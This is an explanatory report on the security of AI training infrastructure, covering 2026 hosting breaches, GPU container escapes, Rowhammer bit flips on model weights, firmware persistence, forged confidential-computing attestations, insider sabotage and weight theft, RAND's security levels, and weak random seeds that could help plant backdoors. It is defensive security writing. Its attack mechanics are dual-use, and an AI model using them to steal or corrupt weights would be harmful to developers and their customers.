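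Customers were still training the incomplete models, so this was theft from the training pipeline itself. The thieves may not have cared much about the models, however. Fireworks links the early October breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking, and a working key is more useful for that than half-trained weights.

The damage spread to Fireworks' customers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's marketplace cache served the extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. Uber lost drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that it had built for its supplier. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the company's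 workspaces were exposed. All three companies point to Fireworks, but David notes that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine hosting companies, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October. They found no single flaw that linked the attacks, and Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI all blamed stolen or misused credentials. Zeabur is shutting down as a result.

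### How containers separate customers

An intruder with stolen credentials can get in as if they were staff. A paying customer can also attack a host from inside by breaking through the barrier between customers on the same machine.

That barrier is often a container. The kernel, the core of the operating system, lets the programs in a container see only their own files, processes and network connections, and limits how much memory and processor time they can use. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program that sets containers up, can let a customer's program break out of its container. After such a container escape, an attacker with full administrator rights on the underlying machine, the host, can read or change whatever the other customers are running.

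A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container. Each customer gets a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor keeps these computers apart. But containers start faster and use less memory. Wiz found that AI service providers tend to run customers' models and training jobs in containers, with several customers sharing a GPU.

GPUs make containers harder to isolate from the host. A program in a container needs the host's driver to use the GPU, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects the container to that driver at startup. The toolkit therefore runs with high privileges on the host while it handles an image, the package of files from which a container starts. On many services, the customer supplies that image.

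### Flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, to Nvidia on 1 September 2024. The toolkit checked a file and used it a moment later, so a specially built container image could replace the file between the two steps. The attacker could then read the host's entire file system, and use that access to take control of the program that manages containers and run commands as administrator.

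The flaw affected every version up to 1.16.1, except where operators used a newer method of attaching devices. An operator's risk depended on whose images it ran. On a personal workstation, an attacker had to trick the owner into downloading a malicious image. On a shared cluster, anyone with permission to start a container could attack the other users, and on a GPU cloud that accepted customers' own containers, any customer could. A firewall would have protected an exposed Ray dashboard but could not stop this attack because it arrived inside the image.

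Nvidia released a fix on 26 September 2024, but Trend Micro, a security company, found that attackers could still use the same weakness (The Hacker News, 2025). Version 1.17.4 closed the remaining gap, unless an administrator had turned on an optional compatibility feature.

In May 2025, Wiz found another way to break out of a container. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a helper program that ran with administrator rights on the host accepted settings from the customer's image, and an attacker could make it run hostile code with three lines of configuration. Wiz considered GPU clouds with shared machines most at risk, since one malicious customer could steal or alter the models of all the others on the same hardware. Operators who could not upgrade at once could switch the helper off. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), a CISA assessment dated 18 July 2025 lists no known exploitation.

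Another check-then-use flaw like the 2024 one appeared in July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives the fixed version, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) gives the severity.

| Flaw | Made public | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 (the incomplete fix) | February 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.4 |
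| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

After both of its discoveries, Wiz advised operators to back up containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines (simulated computers). If each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, a customer who escapes from a container should reach only their own virtual machine.

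### When the stronger barrier fails

Attackers have since reached hypervisors too. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed a breach on 6 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that an attacker used a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into a container. Malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual servers communicated with outside addresses. The company logged the first attempt on 29 November and had not confirmed any theft of personal data, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

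NHN Cloud did not say which flaw the attacker used, so other operators could not tell whether they had already patched it. There were many candidates, as Nvidia had disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September in its GPU drivers and in its software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the drivers, 63 of them high-severity, and reports that some in the sharing software were critical.

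The kernel can fail as well. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory on the live systems of Vercel, a hosting company. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. On a training host, a thief could steal another customer's weights by reading memory, without running any code there.

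### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker who shares a GPU may be able to damage a model without escaping from a container. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Researchers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed it in the memory of an Nvidia GPU.

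Researchers flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and then used such flips to change the weights of image recognition models. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its remaining digits. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554 and has far more effect than the others. A single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

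For the attack to work, the attacker's program must use the same GPU as the victim's and have its data in nearby memory rows. The researchers got no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory. A model that gets nearly everything wrong is easy to notice. If the error jumped suddenly during training, engineers would probably go back to an earlier checkpoint, so this attack suits disruption better than planting a backdoor.

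Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra bits with each block of data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and usually detect two. It stops GPUHammer, which produced only single-bit flips. On the A6000, ECC makes models run up to 10% slower and uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes. The card comes with ECC off, and Nvidia responded to the research by recommending that customers turn it on.

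The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an August 2026 attack that defeats ECC on Nvidia workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory, so ECC is no longer enough to protect these cards. On the A6000, the attack also gave the attacker administrator rights on the host. An intruder with those rights could copy a model or make chosen changes to it, which is far more useful than ruining its accuracy. A university lab that shares workstation cards has more reason to worry about this result than a company training on data-centre chips with other memory.

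### Firmware that outlasts a reinstallation

After a break-in, administrators usually wipe a server's disks and reinstall the operating system. This does not remove malicious firmware, which is stored in separate memory chips on the motherboard and on parts such as network cards. Some firmware runs before the operating system, so it can infect a clean installation the next time the server starts.

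The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is an especially useful target for attackers. It is a small computer on the server's motherboard with its own processor, memory and network connection. Administrators use it to restart, repair and reinstall servers remotely, even when the main processor is off. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same, and security software on the main operating system may not detect it.

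In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether changes to a BMC would survive a change of customer. Its researchers rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, added a user account and returned the machine. When they rented the same server again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. IBM then began reinstalling the BMC firmware between customers.

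Criminals and spies have used this route too. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malware in the management chips of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware repeatedly wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while appearing to install them. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, software for such chips that many server makers use. The flaw let attackers bypass the login and was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. CISA added it to the agency's list of exploited flaws that June. On a training cluster, an attacker could use such access to shut down machines during a run or to return after every clean-up.

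### Checking firmware at start-up

A hardware root of trust is a chip, or part of one, with first instructions and keys that software cannot change. When the server powers on, this chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the kernel. If a check fails, verified start-up, often called secure boot, stops the machine or makes it restore a clean copy. The server can also record a hash of each piece, and a scheduler elsewhere can then refuse to send training jobs or keys to a machine whose hashes are wrong.

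Such checks would expose altered firmware like the firmware Eclypsium left on IBM's server, but genuine firmware can still be unsafe. An attacker may be able to install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the chip refuses older versions. The checking code can also have flaws. In 2025 Binarly, another firmware security company, found that some Supermicro servers would accept altered BMC firmware despite their root of trust. Attackers could exploit the MegaRAC flaw without altering firmware, so operators also have to patch their BMCs and keep them on a separate network that customers cannot reach.

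### Clean machines and dedicated machines

Providers can leave data behind as well as firmware. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in which GPUs from AMD, Apple and other makers did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. On one AMD card, a spying program could collect about 181 megabytes for each question to a language model with 7 billion weights, enough to reconstruct the answer. Nvidia's chips did not have the flaw. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its container service could also expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. On a training machine, the leftover data could include part of a dataset or a checkpoint.

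A provider should therefore clear GPU memory, wipe the disks and reinstall known firmware before it hands a machine to the next customer. Encrypting each customer's disk with a separate key makes the wipe quicker, because destroying the key makes the data unreadable.

A customer who rents whole machines does not share them with other customers. Someone who escapes from a container on a dedicated server finds only the same customer's work, and other customers cannot hammer the server's GPU memory. The customer pays for the machine even when it is idle, but large training runs fill whole machines anyway, so the extra cost falls mainly on small fine-tuning jobs and experiments.

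A dedicated machine would not have stopped intruders who came in through the provider, as at Fireworks in late October, or who held valid credentials. David advises companies to restrict each key they give a supplier to particular data and networks, send as little data as possible, and practise cutting the supplier off. Uber cut its connections on 9 October, the day its supplier told it of the breach, but the intruder had read Uber's data two days earlier. In two cases that Read and McCarthy studied, thieves tested keys within 30 minutes of stealing them. Nobody can count on cancelling a key that fast, so limiting what the key can open matters more.

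### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Nvidia extended the idea to GPUs with the H100, which encrypts data on its way to and from the processor and blocks the host from reading the GPU's memory.

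Before sending anything valuable, the customer asks for an attestation, a statement of which hardware and software the machine is running, signed with a key inside the chip. The customer releases the key that decrypts the weights or data only if the statement is as expected. Malware on a hypervisor, like the code found at NHN Cloud, should then be able to read only encrypted memory. A compromised package inside the protected machine could still read everything, because the encryption only blocks access from outside.

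Researchers broke this protection with three attacks in 2025. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Approximate cost of equipment | Memory type | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

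SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. Battering RAM's board behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects the processor to addresses the attacker controls. The other two attacks record encrypted data as it passes. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can match repeated patterns and work out secret keys.

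TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers and recovered the keys that sign Intel's attestations. An attacker with those keys can forge a statement that a machine is protected. The researchers also used this to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. A customer could check the statement correctly and still send a model's weights to an unprotected machine.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access to the server, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Fresh randomness for every write to memory would hide the patterns, but it would reduce speed and take up storage on servers with terabytes of memory. The attacks do require someone to open a server and install a device, but cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who do not want to trust the operator, whose staff can open the servers. A remote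 customer cannot tell a forged attestation from a genuine one, so a developer who rents protected machines still has to find out where they are and who has physical access to them.

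## Insiders: sabotage of training and theft of weights

Every AI developer has to give some of its staff the access that outside attackers try to steal. An engineer who repairs a failing training run can usually read its checkpoints, and one who writes the training code can change what the model learns. Firewalls and encrypted memory do little against insiders, who already have access to the systems these defences protect. Two well-known cases are an intern's alleged sabotage of training at ByteDance and an engineer's theft of data-centre designs from Google.

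### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal on 19 October, after rumours spread on the messaging service WeChat. The company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a translation published by Futurism. The intern belonged to the advertising technology team, according to the South China Morning Post, and ByteDance reported the misconduct to industry associations and the intern's university.

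The company rejected much of the rest of the story.

| Claim | ByteDance's response |
|---|---|
| An intern deliberately disrupted model training | Confirmed |
| The sabotage affected commercial projects, online services or large language models | Denied |
| It disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs | Denied |
| It cost millions of dollars | Called exaggerated |
| The intern had worked in ByteDance's AI Lab | Denied |

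The method and motive are less certain. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* repeats online rumours that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources and used malware from Hugging Face to add broken code to a model. If so, the attack may have resembled those that use model files that run code when opened.

The rumoured losses, which Yicai puts at tens of millions of dollars, would have required a long disruption. At $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs cost $384,000 a day, so losing $10 million would mean wasting all of them for about 26 days. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), enough to run those GPUs for about three days. Although the company had a reason to play down the damage in public, it had no obvious reason to claim too little in court.

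### Why sabotage looks like an ordinary failure

Training runs crash so often that one more crash attracts little suspicion, and faulty chips can spoil results silently. A saboteur can imitate either problem by stopping a process or altering a few calculations. Small changes may be harder to notice than crashes. If a colleague's experiment gives slightly worse results each time, the team may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it.

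*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, recommends monitoring the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A sudden jump in the loss shows that something has gone wrong, but either a bad batch of data or a malicious change can produce it, so investigators need other records to find the cause.

| What the team sees | Innocent cause | Possible sabotage | Useful records |
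|---|---|---|---|
| A job stops | Failed chip or network link | Someone ended the process | Hardware errors; commands by each account |
| The loss jumps or stops falling | Bad data or unsuitable settings | Someone changed the code or settings | Hashes of the code and settings that the job loaded |
| A job cannot resume | Incomplete write to disk | Someone altered the checkpoint | Hash from when the job saved it; storage access log |
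| Two identical experiments disagree | Random variation | Someone changed the data order or starting values | Random seeds; list of data batches |

Engineers can also restart the run from the last good checkpoint, on different machines but with the recorded code, settings and data. If the problem returns, it probably lies in the code, settings, data or checkpoint. If it disappears, they should look for faulty hardware or another program that was running on the original machines. This test takes computing time away from the main run, so teams are unlikely to do it after every crash.

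### Linwei Ding's thefts from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the GPUs in its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he took more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A monitoring tool that searched for the original files would presumably not have flagged the PDFs.

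The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. They would help a rival build a training cluster, but they did not include model weights. Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai.

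Google already had many of the controls that security guides recommend. It required a second login factor, logged file transfers, and compared the locations of employees' badge scans with those of their network logins. Yet Ding's first batch of uploads went unnoticed until 29 December 2023, 19 months after he began.

Google had a chance to find Ding's earlier uploads sooner. It detected new uploads that he made from China on 2 December, and an investigator questioned him six days later. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his full network history only after it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Investigators also found that a colleague, at Ding's request, had scanned his badge at the office on three days in December while he was in China.

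Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers argued that he never used or transferred the secrets. They also said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied. Prosecutors said that Google had restricted the trade secrets to people who needed them for their jobs. Both claims about access could be true, because prosecutors counted only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

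A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. On 20 August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", whereas the Justice Department had called it "a calculated breach of trust" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If the judge was right, a thief who was not especially skilled went undetected for 19 months.

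On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He was appealing his conviction in October, when the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

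### RAND's five security levels

Google's controls show why a list of measures is a poor guide to how safe a developer is. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a common scale that rates developers by which attackers they could probably stop. It focuses on weights because they combine the value of the data, methods and computing power that go into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief who had its weights would need only computers to run it and the model's design, which the weights might reveal.

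The levels assume attackers with increasing resources:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
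| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders first appear at level 3, but a foreign intelligence service could also recruit an employee as part of a larger operation at level 4 or 5.

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine categories, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* also uses. Attackers can run unauthorised code, use stolen credentials, undermine the access control system or bypass the main defences. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, gain unusual access to data or networks, enter the building, or compromise a supplier. The last category is human intelligence, which includes bribing or threatening employees and placing an agent on the staff.

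Most entries on the list have a precedent in a real attack on a computer system. RAND included others if most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or if several reported secret cases. The estimates of who could carry out each attack are averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and a lab cannot measure its own level directly.

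In 2024 RAND thought labs could make several urgent improvements within about a year, including keeping weights in fewer places and starting insider-threat programmes. Nobody could yet reach level 5, which would need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. RAND suggested that development could take around five years. According to SecurityWeek, RAND thought current methods were unlikely to secure future models that had to interact with the internet. Companies earn money from models by connecting them to customers, so complete isolation is practical mainly during training and research.

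The scale covers only theft, not sabotage like that at ByteDance. A lab could guard its weights well and still leave its training code open to every intern. Ding's files do not fit the scale well either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out a second set of five levels for know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of this know-how is short enough to pass on in a brief conversation.

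### Where the leading labs stand

The lower-level measures for protecting know-how in RAND's 2026 report match good industry practice that RAND says most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is weak evidence about how well developers protect weights, and it does not establish any particular company's level.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard with the release of Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. It did not cover employees who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process weights. On that point it fell short of RAND's level 3, which covers insiders.

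Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its safety framework. It recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. These recommendations were for the whole industry and did not show which level Google had reached.

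Work on level 5, the highest level, is at the design stage. The SL5 Task Force formed in 2025 to develop plans and prototypes so that labs could adopt it quickly if they decided they needed it. Some of the necessary changes affect buildings and chips, which a lab cannot replace in the few weeks between two models.

### Defences and their cost to researchers

The most direct way to prevent theft is to keep few copies of the weights and let few people read them. This is hard because a lab uses its weights in several places. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists the five that RAND identified: training, research, internal use, public services and customers' own premises. RAND notes that most work does not require free access to the whole file. A researcher can send questions to a model through an interface that returns answers without releasing the weights.

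Some researchers need more access to a model than its answers give them. People who study its internal workings have to read its calculations, and a fine-tuning team has to change its weights. They can work on a protected machine that holds the only copy, but then they have to queue and cannot easily try a new tool. At least one famous leak came from people with permission to hold the files. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

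**Two-person approval** requires one engineer to request access to the weights for a stated purpose and a second to approve it. The system then issues a credential that expires when the work should be finished. A lone thief therefore needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. A colleague was willing to scan Ding's badge for him, so the approver must know what they are approving and be free to refuse. The request and approval must also come from different people, not just different accounts. In the October LiteLLM attack, one intruder used two engineers' stolen tokens to start and approve the malicious release.

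Requiring a second person's approval for every action is expensive. If a run on 1,024 GPUs crashes at midnight and waits until 8 a.m. for a second engineer to approve the restart, the idle machines cost about $16,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A lab can avoid most of this cost by letting the scheduler restart approved jobs automatically and requiring a second person only when somebody wants to change a job or copy its checkpoints. In a team of four, however, the approver may often be asleep or on holiday, and people will be strongly tempted to share passwords.

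**Limits on outgoing data.** Model weights are large, so a lab can slow their theft by capping the traffic that leaves its weight storage. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. The 132-gigabyte Apertus model would take about 37 hours, or about nine if the thief stored each weight with a quarter of the usual bits, with some loss of quality. The cap therefore needs an alarm, and it has to apply to the total across all accounts and routes, because a thief could otherwise split the file among them.

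Anthropic's limits on how much data can leave its systems inconvenience staff who move datasets between sites or send large files to partners, and each exception made for them gives a thief another route to try. Anthropic accepts the inconvenience because it expects eventually to set the limits low enough that even an intruder who has taken over other systems would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone notices. Working out which data legitimately leaves the company has also helped it detect attacks.

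A cap does little to protect smaller secrets, and Ding's PDFs would probably have passed under it. A recorder can also carry a conversation out of the building without touching the company's network. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* covers a former engineer accused in October 2026 of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

A lab can require a second engineer to approve each change to the training code before it is merged, and set the cluster to run only approved versions. This makes crude sabotage risky and records who made each change. It would not stop someone who can alter a program already running on a machine, or load a malicious model file into it. RAND's lifecycle guide therefore also recommends isolating training environments and giving each person only the access their work requires. An intern could then stop or change their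 own training jobs but not a colleague's.

Review conflicts with how researchers work, since they may try many small changes in a day and discard most of them. A sensible compromise is to let them experiment freely on a separate cluster with small models and public data, and to require review for shared libraries and large runs. Anyone on the separate cluster could still sabotage the small experiments there, and that cluster is where an aggrieved junior colleague is most likely to have access.

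Training machines should send their logs immediately to an append-only system run by a different team, so that staff cannot edit them. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a missing or altered entry breaks the chain of hashes. Cluster administrators should have no administrator rights over the logs, because they are the most likely suspects and could otherwise erase the evidence.

Google still had the records in the Ding case, but nobody examined the right ones for 19 months. A more useful rule would have been to search an employee's whole transfer history as soon as one suspicious upload was found. This takes researchers almost no time, but it increases surveillance of staff, and investigators will spend many hours on innocent uploads.

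The labs' main reason for refusing stricter controls is competition. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, warned that stronger security could slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available. The company has also argued that society gains much less from one lab protecting a dangerous model if others leave similar models unprotected. This is a fair point about the public benefit, and one reason lawmakers have begun to impose duties to protect weights. It is less convincing about a lab's own interests, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses its lead if a rival gets the weights, whatever security other labs have.

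## Finding flaws in training software and fixing them in time

Attackers often use flaws that are already known. Criminals were still exploiting Ray's lack of a login in late 2025, two years after researchers had found it. A developer has to find flaws early and get the fixes onto every machine that needs them. In 2026 AI made finding flaws much cheaper, but for most fixes a person still has to check a report and change the code.

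### Six ways to look for flaws

Threat modelling is a way to find mistakes in a system's design, ideally before anyone writes the code. Developers list what an attacker would want, such as weights or credentials, draw how data and commands move between machines, and ask who could be at the other end of each connection. A team that drew a Ray cluster this way would have had to write down that anyone who can reach the dashboard can run code, and then check whether its network kept outsiders away from it. The method depends on somebody thinking of the right attack, and it does not reveal coding errors.

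In code analysis, people or programs examine source code without running it. An analyst can use a tool like CodeQL to search for every path by which text from a downloaded file reaches a function that runs commands. Digregorio and colleagues found their six flaws in Keras and Skops by reading the source. Tools cover far more code than a person can, but they find only patterns that somebody has described, and they raise many false alarms.

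Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. A typical fuzzer starts from valid files, changes a few bytes and runs the program on the result. It keeps any variant that reaches new parts of the code, changes that one further, and repeats this millions of times. Fuzzing works best on programs written in languages such as C++, which much of PyTorch's core uses. In these programs, a wrong length in a file's header can cause a write past the end of reserved memory, which an attacker may be able to use to run code. Fuzzers usually miss flaws that cause no visible error. For example, a fuzzer would not have flagged Ray for accepting jobs from strangers, because Ray was designed to accept them.

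Most code on a training cluster comes from other people, and a team rarely has time to analyse it all. Dependency scanning at least shows which known flaws that code contains. The team keeps a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every package with its version and supplier, including the packages that other packages depend on. A scanner compares the list with catalogues of known flaws. If the list contains a version of Ray older than 2.52.0, for example, the scanner should report CVE-2025-62593, the flaw that exposed developers' laptops to malicious web pages.

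Component lists are also useful after an attack. On 24 March 2026, a company with up-to-date lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and found the affected machines in minutes, even where an agent toolkit had installed the package. A scanner could not have warned the company beforehand, because no catalogue contains a malicious version until somebody reports it. A match also doesn't prove that a system is in danger, since the program may never use the flawed function. Scanners need the same precautions as any other outside package, as the compromise of Trivy showed. Training teams should also list downloaded models and datasets, which ordinary software lists leave out.

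Penetration testers attack a running system with its owner's permission. They can find combinations of weaknesses that look minor separately, like the notebook with a plain-text password that led Hawkins's team to a client's models. A scan for known software flaws would have missed that. But testers try only the routes they choose, and their results go out of date as soon as somebody starts a new cluster.

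A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid report, usually more for a more serious flaw. This attracts people with skills that the developer's own staff may lack. Somebody has to read all the reports, including the wrong ones, and AI has made reports very easy to write.

### An audit of random numbers

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries generate random numbers. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, choose the order of the data and temporarily switch off parts of the model so that it does not rely too much on any of them. Training also uses them for differential privacy, in which a developer adds random noise so that the trained model does not reveal whether a particular person's data was included.

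Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the seed and the formula can reproduce the sequence. Noise added to protect privacy therefore needs an unpredictable seed and a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical calculation can distinguish from true randomness.

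The researchers, from Purdue University, checked where each library gets its seed, which generators it offers and how its developers test them. They found several weak defaults.

| Software | Default | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch on 32-bit Windows | Seed from the system clock | An attacker may guess the time |
| Keras | Seed is the fixed text "global_seed" | Everyone has the same seed |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | Seed between 1 and 1 billion | An attacker can try every value |
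| TensorFlow Privacy, when combining updates from many users | Seed from the system clock | An attacker may reconstruct the privacy noise |
| Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch | Generator that is not cryptographically secure | Weaker privacy than users may expect |

Only Opacus and another privacy library, Diffprivlib, offered secure randomness. The add-on that provides it for Opacus had not been updated since 2021 and needed extra effort to work with current versions of PyTorch.

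The clock-based seed matters most in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each sends an update to a server, which combines the updates and adds noise. If the clock counts in microseconds, a malicious participant who can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window has only 10 million possible seeds to try. At a million guesses a second, trying them all takes ten seconds, while trying every possible value of a random 64-bit seed would take about 585,000 years. With the right seed, the attacker can calculate the noise, subtract it and try to reconstruct other participants' data from what remains.

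Predictable seeds are less dangerous when a company trains a language model on its own cluster. An attacker who can only predict the order of the data gains little, and a project that wants others to repeat its runs has to publish its seeds anyway. An attacker who can change the random numbers, perhaps through a compromised package, is more dangerous. Earlier research that Prabhu and colleagues cite found that reordering the data can slow training or plant a backdoor. Training on clean data after the last poisoned example weakens a backdoor, so this attacker might also try to move poisoned documents to the end of the run.

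Prabhu and colleagues informed the developers before publishing. This practice is called coordinated disclosure: the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the developer time to fix it before the details become public. They do not report how the developers responded. They argue that open-source developers may lack the time to fix even known flaws promptly, so they also built RNGGuard, a tool that users can run themselves.

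RNGGuard uses CodeQL to find every PyTorch function that depends on a few basic random-number functions, then replaces unsafe calls while a training script runs. On a small image model, this lengthened one pass through the data from 15 seconds to 22. Testing the random numbers statistically during training raised the time to 132 seconds. Loading data took up to 98% of the time in these runs, so the slowdown may be proportionally smaller for a large language model, which spends much more time on calculation.

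Statistical tests can catch a random number generator whose output an attacker has skewed, but not one with a guessable seed, because its numbers still look random. Somebody had to read the code to find these flaws, since an existing tool for auditing differential privacy also failed to distinguish secure generators from insecure ones. With protection against a separate rounding problem switched on, the tool reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with a secure generator and in 32 of 60 with an insecure one.

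### What developers report

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied the security problems that developers discuss in public. They collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models. Only about 1% contained an obvious term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", so they trained a small language model to recognise security discussions by their content. It identified 312,868 posts, or 14%.

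That figure is a poor guide to the number of flaws. Many people may post about the same problem, and the researchers counted accidents as well as attacks. They also tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of which concerned security.

They then read a sample of 753 posts and identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution, which fall into four groups: system and software, external tools and ecosystem, models, and data. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most common issues. Problems with models and data, such as malicious output or leaks of sensitive information, often had no concrete solution.

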